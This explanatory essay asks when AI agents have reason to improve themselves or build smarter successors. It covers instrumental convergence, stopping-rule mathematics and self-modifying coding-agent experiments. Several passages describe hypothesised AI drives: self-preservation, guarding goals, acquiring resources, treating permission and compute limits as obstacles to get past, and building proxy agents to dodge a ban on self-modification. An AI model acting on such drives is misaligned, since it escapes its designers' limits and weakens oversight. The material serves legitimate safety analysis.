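# When a limited agent has reason to make itself smarter or build a smarter successor

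## The argument that any capable agent would want to be smarter

In recursive self-improvement, each AI system helps produce a successor that is better at making further improvements. Writers on the future of AI have long argued that this process would start almost on its own, because a capable system would achieve more of whatever it is trying to achieve by being smarter. It would therefore put effort into becoming smarter, then use the ability it gained to do so again. If these writers are right, even a limited agent such as a chess machine or a mail sorter would outgrow its limits in the course of doing its job. If they are right only about some agents, the others have reason to stay roughly as they are, and a forecaster needs to know which are which. Recursive self-improvement was purely theoretical for half a century. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) reports in *Is Recursive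 Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI companies are now starting to pursue it, with systems that can program, do mathematics and work coherently for long stretches.

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions for their expected results, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. Saying that an AI system "wants" something is shorthand. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) points out that the reasoning requires no real mental states, only a system that acts as if it had them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Growth formulas need something countable, so capability (A), the amount of useful work an agent does per unit of time, stands in for intelligence. A translator who goes from ten pages a day to twenty has doubled A. This measure is rough, because a translator whose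 pages become more accurate has also improved, even though the page count may not change.

### The argument in four steps

1. Greater ability helps with almost any goal.
2. An agent able enough to plan ahead sees this, and so has a reason to raise its own ability even if nobody gave it that aim.
3. A more able agent is also better at raising ability, because designing capable systems is itself a task that takes ability.
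4. The agent therefore invests in improvement early, and invests again after each gain.

The "almost" in the first step allows for some odd cases. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible, and a pair of AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one might do best by destroying itself so that the stronger one can pursue the goal alone. Such cases are rare enough that they barely weaken a claim about typical agents.

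The fourth step is the one that matters to forecasters. According to Salib, most forecasts of AI risk assume that a system would improve itself "to the maximum extent possible" as soon as it could. He rejects this assumption because, in his view, an AI has as much to fear from a smarter successor as people do. The argument for the assumption requires both a loop, in which greater ability makes an agent better at increasing its ability, and a motive for the agent to improve itself. The idea of the loop is several decades older than that of the motive.

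### The loop: von Neumann and Good

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) finds a forerunner in the mathematician John von Neumann's 1949 lectures. Von Neumann proposed that automata below a certain critical size can build only automata less complicated than themselves, so each generation is simpler than the last. Above that size, an automaton can build others more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive".

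The statistician I. J. Good turned this into a claim about intelligence. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) imagined people using a sufficiently good machine to design a better one, with an explosion to follow. In the more widely quoted *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations omit that condition.

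Good added a derivation of the loop, which follows from the definition in two lines and assumes nothing about hardware or programming. But it starts from the very strong assumption that the machine already outdoes every human designer, so the passage doesn't help with an agent that is merely competent. It also doesn't give the machine any reason to build a better one. Good showed that the machine could do so, and in the 1959 version people assign it the work.

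### The motive: Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a system that looks ahead will be "highly motivated" to find improvements to its own software or hardware. Such changes last, so a better algorithm, unlike an ordinary action, helps with everything the system does afterwards. He called this tendency a drive, along with others such as self-protection and the acquisition of resources. In the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a chess robot. Nobody tells the robot to study its own code, but it has reason to do so because faster algorithms would improve its chess for as long as it plays. He stressed that the argument holds however the system is built and whatever its goal is.

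Because the change would be permanent, the robot also has reason to be cautious. Even a slight change to its goal would spoil its whole future by its present standards. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to guard their goals. Whether they would guard their goals is still disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

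Omohundro's agents are rational in the economist's sense: they maximise expected utility. A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the action and the sum runs over the outcomes *o*. Suppose a chess program counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A solid move that wins 60 per cent of the time, draws 30 per cent and loses 10 per cent has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. A bold move that wins 70 per cent of the time and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.70, so the program plays the solid one. A stronger program may find a third move that is better than both, and it may estimate the outcome probabilities of the first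 two more accurately.

Omohundro argued that an AI would behave this way by appealing to a theorem of microeconomics, which says that an agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser risks losing resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off. Omohundro thought that a system able to inspect itself would remove such flaws before anyone exploited them, if the repair did not take too many resources. Bostrom was less convinced, because an agent that expects no sharp bookmaker, or that simply refuses bets, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them. The resources needed for the repair therefore matter more than Omohundro's conclusion suggests.

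### Bostrom's narrower claim

Bostrom restated the idea in terms of goals and dropped the word "drive" because he thought it suggested an inner urge. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns, which hardly anyone has a drive to fill out. People with very different lives all do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with most other things they want. His instrumental convergence thesis generalises the example: some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

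Bostrom includes cognitive enhancement on the list because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, but he notes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. Intelligence also takes time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing to maintain, so an agent may sensibly prefer less of it. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He draws the stronger conclusion, that a rational agent would place a "very high" value on becoming smarter, only for an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and stands to become the first superintelligence, with a chance of shaping the whole future to its liking.

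Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later put part of the thesis into mathematics. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, looks over every strategy that its resources allow and takes the one that leads to the final state it values most. Extra resources enlarge the set of strategies. If F is the old set and F′ a larger set that contains it, then

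max U over F′ ≥ max U over F

because the old best strategy is still available. So resources never hurt, and they help whenever the best strategy of all requires them. This is the sound core of the first step, and the model makes it easy to see how little it covers. The agent already finds the best strategy open to it, so nothing in the model corresponds to becoming better at finding one. Only the final state counts, so delay is free. And the results about gathering resources in places the agent does not otherwise care about apply to gains that pay for themselves, out of means the rest of the plan leaves idle. A real agent that wants to be smarter usually has to take the time and computing power from its other work.

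In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) combined the motive for self-improvement with the feedback loop it could start. Chapter 7 lists cognitive enhancement among the same five instrumental goals. Across the book, Bostrom asks whether people could build a "seed AI", an early system designed to improve itself, under conditions that would let them survive the resulting intelligence explosion. Most later writing on the subject, including Salib's, addresses this combined argument.

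### Successors, and three ways of being limited

An agent can become smarter by changing itself or by building something smarter. In both cases, the more capable system can be called a "successor". Conitzer recalls that a working group on recursive self-improvement had to ask whether that term still applies when people carry out some of the steps. It does under the definition given at the start, which requires only that each system help produce the next.

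An agent that rewrites its own code is replaced by the result, while one that builds a separate system has to share the world with it. Salib notes that the two will compete for resources if either can reach its goal without the other reaching its own. The distinction is less sharp for software, because a program that can copy itself, move between machines and swap memories has little reason to care about one particular running copy. Bostrom suggests that for such agents, the survival of the goal is a large part of what survival means. The distinction still matters in practice, because a rule against self-modification doesn't rule out building another system. In an example from Omohundro, designers make a system averse to altering its own code, and it might respond by building proxy agents to run the improved computations.

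A capped agent has a limit on its goal, its means or its present ability. These limits are easy to confuse, and they affect different steps of the argument.

A household that wants enough firewood for one winter has a capped goal. Once the shed is full, it has no obvious use for a faster saw. An AI system told to make exactly 32 paperclips seems to have a similar goal, though Bostrom, who gives this example, calls such a goal only apparently limited. A related design is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected result reaches a set level. Caps like these call into question the argument's first step, that greater ability helps.

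A student in a three-hour exam knows she would write better answers after another year of study, but the time limit and the rules prevent her from acting on this. The corresponding limits for an AI system are time, computing power and permissions. Under these limits, the first two steps of the argument still hold, but the fourth is obstructed. Omohundro doubted that such limits would hold, since a capable system with a reason to get past them would treat them as problems to solve.

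A home cook who can follow any recipe but has never managed to invent one is limited by her present ability. She may badly want a better cookbook than the one she learned from, and have time to write it, and still be unable to. Von Neumann's critical size is the same kind of limit. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) suggests that today's language models may fall below a comparable threshold, because they lack full access to a description of their own workings. This kind of limit undermines the argument's third step, which assumes that an improver already exists.

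### Five questions inside one argument

An agent can be under all three caps at once, or under one that never limits what it does. Whether it has reason to become smarter depends on five questions that the four steps conflate. Answering yes to one does not answer any of the others.

The argument leaves five questions open for a limited agent. The first is whether the agent can make itself smarter or build a smarter successor. Good assumed this ability by definition, but an agent that falls short of his definition has to find out whether it has it. The second is whether the gains would come soon enough to be useful. Omohundro's lasting gains require a long future in which to benefit from them, and a system with a deadline on Friday can use them only until then. The third is whether the gains would continue. A smarter agent is better at making improvements, but each improvement may also be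 harder to find than the last, and the argument's third step doesn't establish which effect is larger. The fourth is whether continued gains would help with the agent's particular goal, which may be nearly complete already or may depend on things that more thinking can't speed up. The fifth is whether the successor, either the same agent altered or a separate system, would still pursue that goal.

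## When improving first beats acting now

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* points out that if a gain in intelligence takes far more time and computation than it gives back, a perfectly rational agent may do better to pursue its goal with the intelligence it has, or to put its resources into something else, such as better sensors. Whether improvement is worthwhile depends on how fast the gains come, how long the agent has to use them and how much work there is to do.

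Self-improvement can therefore be treated as an investment. Suppose an agent starts with a capability of A = 1, which lets it do one unit of work a year. It spends s years only improving, then only works. Its growth rate, g, is the proportional rise in capability per year of improvement. Suppose also that the agent can improve and that its successor will pursue exactly the same goal, though either assumption could be false. Figures below without a source are calculated from these assumptions and do not measure any real system.

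### A fixed deadline

Suppose the agent has T years in all, which is a cap on its means. If capability grows exponentially, s years of improvement multiply it by e^(gs) and leave T − s years of work:

total work = e^(gs) × (T − s)

One more day of improvement costs a day's output, and it raises the output of all the remaining days by a small proportion. The exchange pays as long as g × (T − s) is greater than 1. The best plan is therefore to improve for

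s = T − 1/g

years, and an agent for which gT is 1 or less should start work at once.

With g = 0.5 and T = 10, the agent improves for eight years, works for two and does about 109 units of work. If it started work immediately, it would do only 10. With a deadline twenty years off, it would improve for eighteen years and still work only for the last two. With three years, it would improve for one and do 3.3 units instead of 3, which is hardly worth the effort. With two years or less, it has no reason to improve first.

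These results depend heavily on the assumption of exponential improvement. If each year of improvement adds the same amount, so that A = 1 + 0.5s, an agent with ten years should improve for four and will do 18 units of work in total. If each year adds less than the last, with A = 1 + 0.5 ln(1 + s), the agent should stop after about 1.7 years and will do 12.4 units. All three agents have reason to start improving because they begin with the same proportional growth rate of 0.5, but they differ in how soon that rate falls. Whatever the shape of the curve, a good time to stop is when the proportional growth rate equals one divided by the time left.

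Companies that train AI models face a version of this problem. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who must finish training by a set date and wants as much computation per dollar as possible. Starting later gives the developer better chips but less time to run them. The best run again lasts 1/g years. With progress in chips alone, g is 0.281 a year and the best run lasts about 3.6 years. Adding the paper's estimate of progress in algorithms shortens it to 1.2 years, and also adding growth in budgets shortens it to 6.5 months. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the model, later revised the estimate for chips and algorithms together to 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

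### No deadline

An agent with no deadline may still prefer results sooner. Its discount rate, δ, is the yearly rate at which later results count for less, including the yearly chance that someone stops the agent before they arrive. At δ = 0.1, one unit of work a year for ever is worth 1/δ, or 10 units today. If the agent improves for s years and then works indefinitely at the capability it has reached, A(s), the plan is worth

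A(s) × e^(−δs) / δ

This is greatest when the proportional growth rate has fallen to δ. A forester deciding when to fell a single tree follows the same rule. The tree should stand while its timber gains value faster than money in the bank, and be felled when the two rates are equal.

Under a steady risk of shutdown, an agent's expected remaining time doesn't shrink as it would with a deadline. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of being stopped each year can expect about ten more years, and if it survives eight of them, it can still expect about ten. An agent with a ten-year deadline would have only two left. With the same linear gains as before, the agent without a deadline should therefore improve for eight years, compared with four for the agent with one.

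If g stays above δ forever, the rule gives no stopping point. With g = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, each further year of improvement raises the value of the plan by about half. Starting work later is always better, so no best plan exists, and an agent that always switches to the better plan never does any work. Growth economists call this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. Logicians find the same endless deferral when they study agents that reason about their successors.

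Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, compared growth plans for a whole economy under positive, zero and negative discount rates. He found that zero is the lowest rate at which a best plan exists. This condition is weaker than the one here because extra capital in his economy adds less and less, so saving eventually stops being worthwhile. If gains stay exponential, a best plan exists only when the discount rate is above g, and that plan is to start work at once.

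A ceiling on capability also removes the paradox. Suppose the agent's permissions or hardware cap A at 5. With g = 0.5, the agent reaches the cap after 3.2 years, stops growing, and has no further reason to wait. If the cap holds, even an agent with unlimited ambitions can therefore have a definite date for starting work.

### A task that ends

Now suppose the agent has a fixed amount of work to do, W units, and wants to finish as soon as possible. This is a cap on the goal. After s years of exponential improvement the work itself takes W × e^(−gs) years, so the agent finishes at

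s + W × e^(−gs)

The best time to stop improving is

s = ln(gW) / g

With g = 0.5, an agent with ten units of work finishes soonest by spending 3.2 years on improvement and then two on the work. That takes 5.2 years instead of ten. For a task of fewer than two units, improvement isn't worthwhile because it would take more time than it saved. For larger tasks, the best preparation time grows slowly with task size. Making the task ten times larger adds 4.6 years of preparation, however large it already is.

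A capped task therefore justifies spending only a finite time on improvement. The cap limits the agent's final capability far less, because that capability equals gW and so grows in proportion to the task. An agent with ten units of work makes itself five times as capable, while one with a million units improves for about 26 years and becomes 500,000 times as capable.

The table shows the best plan for each kind of growth. An agent that never improves would score 10 in every column, though lower is better in the last column.

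| Capability after s years | Ten-year deadline | No deadline, δ = 0.1 | Ten-unit task |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(0.5s) | improve 8 years, do 109 units | no best plan | improve 3.2 years, finish in 5.2 |
| 1 + 0.5s | improve 4 years, do 18 units | improve 8 years, worth 22.5 units | improve 2.5 years, finish in 6.9 |
| 1 + 0.5 ln(1 + s) | improve 1.7 years, do 12.4 units | improve 2.2 years, worth 12.7 units | improve 1.4 years, finish in 8.4 |

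The last column is for an agent that wants to finish as soon as possible. If the agent only has to finish within ten years and gains nothing by finishing early, it has no reason to improve when it has ten units of work. With twelve units, it would need about half a year of exponential improvement to meet the deadline.

### Waiting for progress that others make

Astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out the rule for capped tasks, half as a joke, in 1999. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked whether someone with a fixed budget and a long calculation should buy a computer now or later. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, which corresponds to a growth rate of about 0.46 a year. A calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's machine should start today.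 For one that would take N months, the best delay is

26 × ln(N / 26)

months. A 41.2-month calculation, for instance, should wait for a year. It then takes 26 months on the new computer and finishes 3.25 months earlier than it would have done without the delay. The researcher can spend the year at the beach.

Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) applies similar reasoning to starships. Travellers who leave now may be overtaken by a faster ship, so each generation has an excuse to leave the voyage to the next. Kennedy called this the incentive trap. His example is a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, the journey would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second. If the available speed doubles every century, the formula for a capped task gives an optimal wait of about 638 years, followed by a 144-year journey.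 Kennedy's own figures, as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), are 635 and 145. Travellers who leave before or after the optimal date will arrive later, so once that date comes they have no reason to keep waiting.

A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that these calculations leave out the benefits of acting early. In 1982 he had run a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine, and a $400 home computer could now do it in under two hours. But waiting would have made sense for him only because other people were building the faster hardware. If every buyer waited, the sales that pay for progress would collapse. He also learned things from writing and testing the program in 1982 that he would not have learned by waiting. Kennedy replied that most commenters had missed his point that a traveller can calculate when to leave to arrive soonest as long as growth is systematic,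 even if it is accelerating.

The reader is right that waiting differs from self-improvement. An agent that improves itself has to use its own time and computing power to make progress, whereas the astronomers benefit from progress without doing that work. An AI system that isn't allowed to change itself, but whose developer will upgrade it next spring, is in the astronomers' position. It may have good reason to put off a long job but no reason to work on its own design.

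### The value of one more computation

An agent faces the same choice on a much smaller scale whenever it decides whether to keep thinking. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied this choice as "rational metareasoning", or reasoning about how much to reason. They valued a computation by how much it can be expected to improve the agent's decision, minus what the agent loses by spending the time. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes part of their book, lists two cases in which a computation is not worthwhile. Either the agent loses more by spending the time than it gains, or the computation cannot make any difference, as when a chess program has only one legal move.

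Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, gave the stopping rule a mathematical form. Suppose a medical program refines a diagnosis while a patient waits. The longer it runs, the better its answer, but each second adds less than the one before, and each second of delay harms the patient by the same amount. The program should stop when the next second would do as much harm as good. If the value of the answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt) and each second of delay costs c, the best stopping time is

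t = ln(k / c) / k

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the program should think for 9.2 seconds. If the penalty for delay doubles to c = 0.08, it should think for only 2.2 seconds, and the gain from thinking drops from 0.23 to 0.02. When c is at least as large as k, it should act immediately.

A better method of thinking, like the faster algorithms of Omohundro's chess robot, improves every later decision, while another second of thought improves only the current one. In Horvitz and Breese's model, an agent can spend time on planning that speeds up its later problem-solving. The value of such an ability over the agent's lifetime is the average gain per problem multiplied by the number of problems it will meet. An improvement that takes too long to be worthwhile for one diagnosis can therefore be worthwhile for a program that will make thousands.

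Choosing when to stop also takes time. Horvitz and Breese treat that time as a constant in their equations, on the grounds that the agent can often use a formula it has already solved. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea through a training reward, based on the value of computation, that balances a model's performance against the amount of computation its reasoning uses.

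### When the growth rate is uncertain

All these rules need an estimate of g, and the best plan can change greatly with it. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) compared an 1804 steam locomotive with the Voyager 1 space probe and found that top speeds had doubled about every 15 years, not every century. At that rate, no one should wait if the journey would already take less than 21.6 years, and the recommended wait before a 12,000-year journey to Barnard's Star falls from 638 years to about 137. Heller did not claim that the trend would continue, and it cannot continue indefinitely because speed can no longer double once it passes half the speed of light. *Simulations* (2012), which applies the same waiting formula to scientific computing, similarly warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

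Overestimating the improvement rate g can leave an agent worse off than never improving. An agent that expects a rate of 0.5 and has a ten-year deadline will improve for eight years. If the true rate is 0.1, it will do only 4.5 units of work, less than half of what it would have done by starting immediately. But uncertainty about g can favour improving for longer. Suppose the agent thinks 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely and must choose its improvement time s in advance. Expected work is highest at about 8.5 years, longer than the eight years the average rate would suggest, because nearly all the expected output comes from the 0.7 case. If the rate is actually 0.3, the agent will do 19 units of work when it could have done 25.

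An agent that can measure its progress can choose better between improving and acting, because it can compare its latest growth rate with the time left. This comparison works well if growth slows steadily, but it can mislead an agent whose progress comes in jumps, since a poor year may come just before a breakthrough. The growth rate may also rise. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time.

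Training runs suggest that developers do not follow the 1/g rule. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the Epoch model on 95 runs. The longest had lasted six months, which is within most of the model's limits. But the average run used chips about two and a half years out of date, with roughly half the cost-efficiency of the best available, so developers were not timing runs to use the newest hardware. New chips appear only every year or two, and most runs are too short for a delay to make a better one available. Members of the open research group EleutherAI also said that progress was too hard to predict for this kind of planning. In a comment on the post, a member of the Epoch team wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year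 to hold. The rule may therefore be useful as a rough bound even though few people use it.

### Learning on the job and improving while working

The calculations so far assume that an agent learns nothing from its work, but people usually learn from theirs, and an AI system may too. Suppose an agent's capability grows at a rate of 0.5 a year while it concentrates on improvement and 0.25 a year while it works. With a ten-year deadline, it should now start work 2.8 years before the end instead of two. It will then do about 148 units of work, compared with about 45 if it worked from the first day. The case for separate preparation weakens as the two rates get closer, and if they are equal, the agent has no reason to delay work.

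An agent that can divide its time between work and improvement does best to improve full-time and then work full-time if half the effort brings half the growth, because early gains multiply everything that follows. Mixing the two helps when extra effort on improvement brings diminishing returns, for instance because experiments take a certain time however many copies of the agent there are. The best plan then is to shift gradually from improvement to work.

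Some improvements can also arrive while work continues. Sevilla and colleagues found that if a developer can add new chips during a training run, rising budgets no longer give it a reason to wait, because it can spend the money as it comes in. With hardware progress alone, the best run length returns to 3.6 years. Better algorithms are harder to add midway, since the developer may have to settle the training recipe at the start, and including them in the model shortens the best run to about ten months. The case for delay is strongest when an agent would have to start its work again to use an improvement.

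### Can current AI agents judge when to stop?

An agent cannot follow any of these rules unless it can roughly estimate how long things take. *AgentTime* (2026) tests whether AI agents can forecast how long a task will take them, estimate afterwards how long it took, and work for as long as a user asks. These are separate skills, so an agent may correctly predict that its first solution will take ten minutes and then waste the other fifty of the hour it was given. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, tends to stop when it considers the task finished.

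*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, gave six models different time limits. Some agents working on an aircraft design kept going past their best version and submitted a worse one. More time was still generally useful, and two shorter runs did not beat one longer run on any task. The longer run was 13 points ahead on training a model but tied on page layout and a gap-filling task. How much time was worth spending depended on the task as well as the agent.

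Automatic stopping rules have so far met the same difficulty. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026), a study of agent systems that must schedule their own improvement alongside serving requests, tested a rule that cuts some reasoning short to save computation. On five families of tasks, the rule cost 5.26 per cent more than a simple fixed budget for the same three skills. The researchers concluded that the balance between cost and quality depends on the workload, and did not claim to have found a stopping rule that works across models.

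## Whether an agent can build something smarter than itself

Deciding when to improve matters only to an agent that can improve. An old objection holds that no agent can make something smarter than itself, because a designer has to understand the design and nobody can fully understand a mind smarter than their own. On this view, every product must fall a little short of its maker. Von Neumann accepted this for automata below a critical size, but not for larger ones.

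Part of the objection is a theorem. Write K(S) for the length of the shortest program that produces an output S. If a program B runs without any outside input and produces S, then

K(S) ≤ K(B) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on B or S. The reason is that "run B" is itself a description of S. A program working alone cannot produce anything much more complex, in this sense, than the program already is.

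But ability depends on more than the length of the shortest description. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) distinguishes an output's complexity from its computational depth, which is the least work needed to produce the output from a description close to the shortest. For example, a chess endgame table lists the result of every position with only a few pieces left, and a short program can compute it, given enough time. Someone who looks up moves in the finished table will play those endings better than the person who wrote the program, and much faster than the program could work them out. Capability has risen, although the shortest description has hardly changed. The theorem also stops applying once an agent takes in outside information, such as data or the result of a test.

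### Building without understanding

A builder also doesn't need to understand what it builds. Humans evolved through a process that involved no understanding. Engineers who train an AI model choose its general structure, its data and a measure of error, and then an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. None of the engineers could have written those weights by hand. In 2017, programs that learned by playing against themselves surpassed every human player at Go and chess, including the people who had designed the learning procedure.

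These cases prove that building something smarter is possible, but not that it takes little time or effort. Evolution took billions of years, so an agent with less time needs a way to find good designs without trying nearly everything.

One way an agent can build a smarter successor is by checking answers, which is often easier than finding them. Most people can check a completed sudoku much faster than they can solve one. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30 per cent of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. A reliable checker can pick out the correct answers, and a successor trained on them may learn to give such answers at the first attempt. Sunehag describes a chess example in which a neural network was trained on the values that an engine's search assigned to moves, and could then play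 strongly without searching.

This method needs a checker and at least one correct attempt to learn from. Many important judgements in research, such as whether a question deserves a year's work, have no quick test. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) argues in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that picking the best answer from several agents only reaches the best single agent's limit sooner.

Scale may also make up for missing insight. Conitzer suggests that an AI might need only a few key algorithmic improvements to train a model more powerful than itself, because larger models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. The AI could do this using only ideas it can understand. But it would need a great deal of hardware, so a limit on its resources could prevent this even if its ideas were good enough.

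### A threshold of ability

A weak agent may fail every time it tries to build something smarter than itself, even if nothing makes success impossible. Most of the changes it proposes may be harmful, and it may be unable to tell which ones are. A simple model gives the threshold an agent must reach to succeed.

Let q be the share of an agent's proposed changes that would help it, and assume that the rest would do equal harm. A test passes a helpful change with probability a and a harmful one with probability b. If the agent keeps every change that passes, it gets better on average only when

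q × a > (1 − q) × b

or, rearranged, when

q > b / (a + b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1. An agent will improve if one in five of its proposals is good, but if only one in twenty is good, it will slowly get worse, because two thirds of the changes it keeps are harmful. If a stricter test lets through only one harmful change in a hundred, the threshold drops to about 0.011 and the weaker agent improves as well. Whether an agent improves therefore depends on the quality of its tests as much as on its ability. Keeping old versions also helps, because an agent that can go back to an earlier copy loses only time when a change turns out badly.

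An agent above the threshold can still run out of useful changes. Conitzer mentions the possibility that recursive self-improvement "fizzles out" after producing somewhat better AI of much the same kind.

### Better tools, better models and better improvers

People use "self-improvement" for three achievements that differ a good deal in difficulty. The first is a better scaffold, which is the software around a model, including its prompts, its tools and the procedure that breaks a task into parts. This is like a teacher writing herself better notes. The second is a newly trained model with better weights, like a pupil who surpasses the teacher in her subject. The third is a successor that is also better at producing further improvements, like a pupil who surpasses the teacher at teaching as well. Only the third keeps the loop in Good's argument going.

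Using extra computation to answer a single question belongs to none of these. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that change a system's state from methods that use more computation on an answer and typically make no lasting change to the system.

Sunehag bases a criterion on the teacher's case. A system makes a recursive gain if the successor it helps build can make the next improvement of similar size with less work, or a bigger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue throughout a sequence of systems. AI development can speed up without meeting this criterion, for instance when developers add more people and machines while each improvement takes more work than the last.

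### How self-modifying coding agents work

The clearest experiments on self-improvement use coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading, writing and running programs. A coding agent is itself a program, so editing its own code is the kind of task it already does.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier theoretical design, the Gödel machine, would rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite was useful. If it could not decide whether a change would help, it would "simply ignore it", according to *Goedel Machines*. Such proofs are out of reach for almost any real change to a real system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with experiment. Their system repeats a short cycle:

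1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a small set of coding tasks, and a larger set if it does well.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

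The archive began with a single agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. After 80 cycles, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves ways to view a file by line and to replace part of the text without rewriting the whole file. They had also learned to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best result.

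Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it disabled. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress came early and then tapered off. When the system discarded the archive and always built on its latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents.

The gains carried over to models that had played no part in the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19 per cent of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. With o3-mini, the score rose only from 23 to 33 per cent, so the same scaffold helps some models much more than others. Part of the improvement also requires more computation, because the agent makes several attempts at each task, so its capability per unit of time may rise by less than its score.

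The agents could not change the underlying model's weights, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits what the system can achieve. Bobadilla-Suarez expects such a system to reach a limit eventually, but thinks that rewriting the scaffold could let it solve more and more tasks for some time before then. He proposes an experiment to test this but has not run it.

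### Good coders and good improvers

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by looking at how well each agent's descendants performed. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the measure that guides the Darwin Gödel Machine's choices had a correlation of only 0.285 with the best score among an agent's descendants, where 1 would be perfect prediction. For another self-improving system, the correlation was 0.444. Some mediocre agents had more successful descendants than some high-scoring agents did.

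Their own system rates an agent by its whole family:

rating = tasks passed by the agent and its descendants / tasks they attempted

An agent that passes six tasks out of ten, and whose descendants pass ten out of forty, is rated 16/50, or 0.32. An agent that passes only four out of ten, but whose descendants pass 26 out of forty, is rated 30/50, or 0.6, and is the better choice of parent. This rating correlated at 0.778 with later success, even after Wang and colleagues removed the results most directly tied to the outcome they were predicting.

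The resulting system improved from 40 to 56.7 per cent on the 60 tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 per cent from the same start. That difference is two tasks, so the reduction in computation is more persuasive. The system used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. A longer run on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Here too, the model's weights did not change.

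The weak correlations are a problem for the third step of the old argument, that a more able agent is also better at raising ability. In these experiments it usually was, but not reliably, even though the two skills should be closer in coding than in any other field. An agent that got better at poetry or tax law would have even less reason to expect this to make it better at reprogramming itself.

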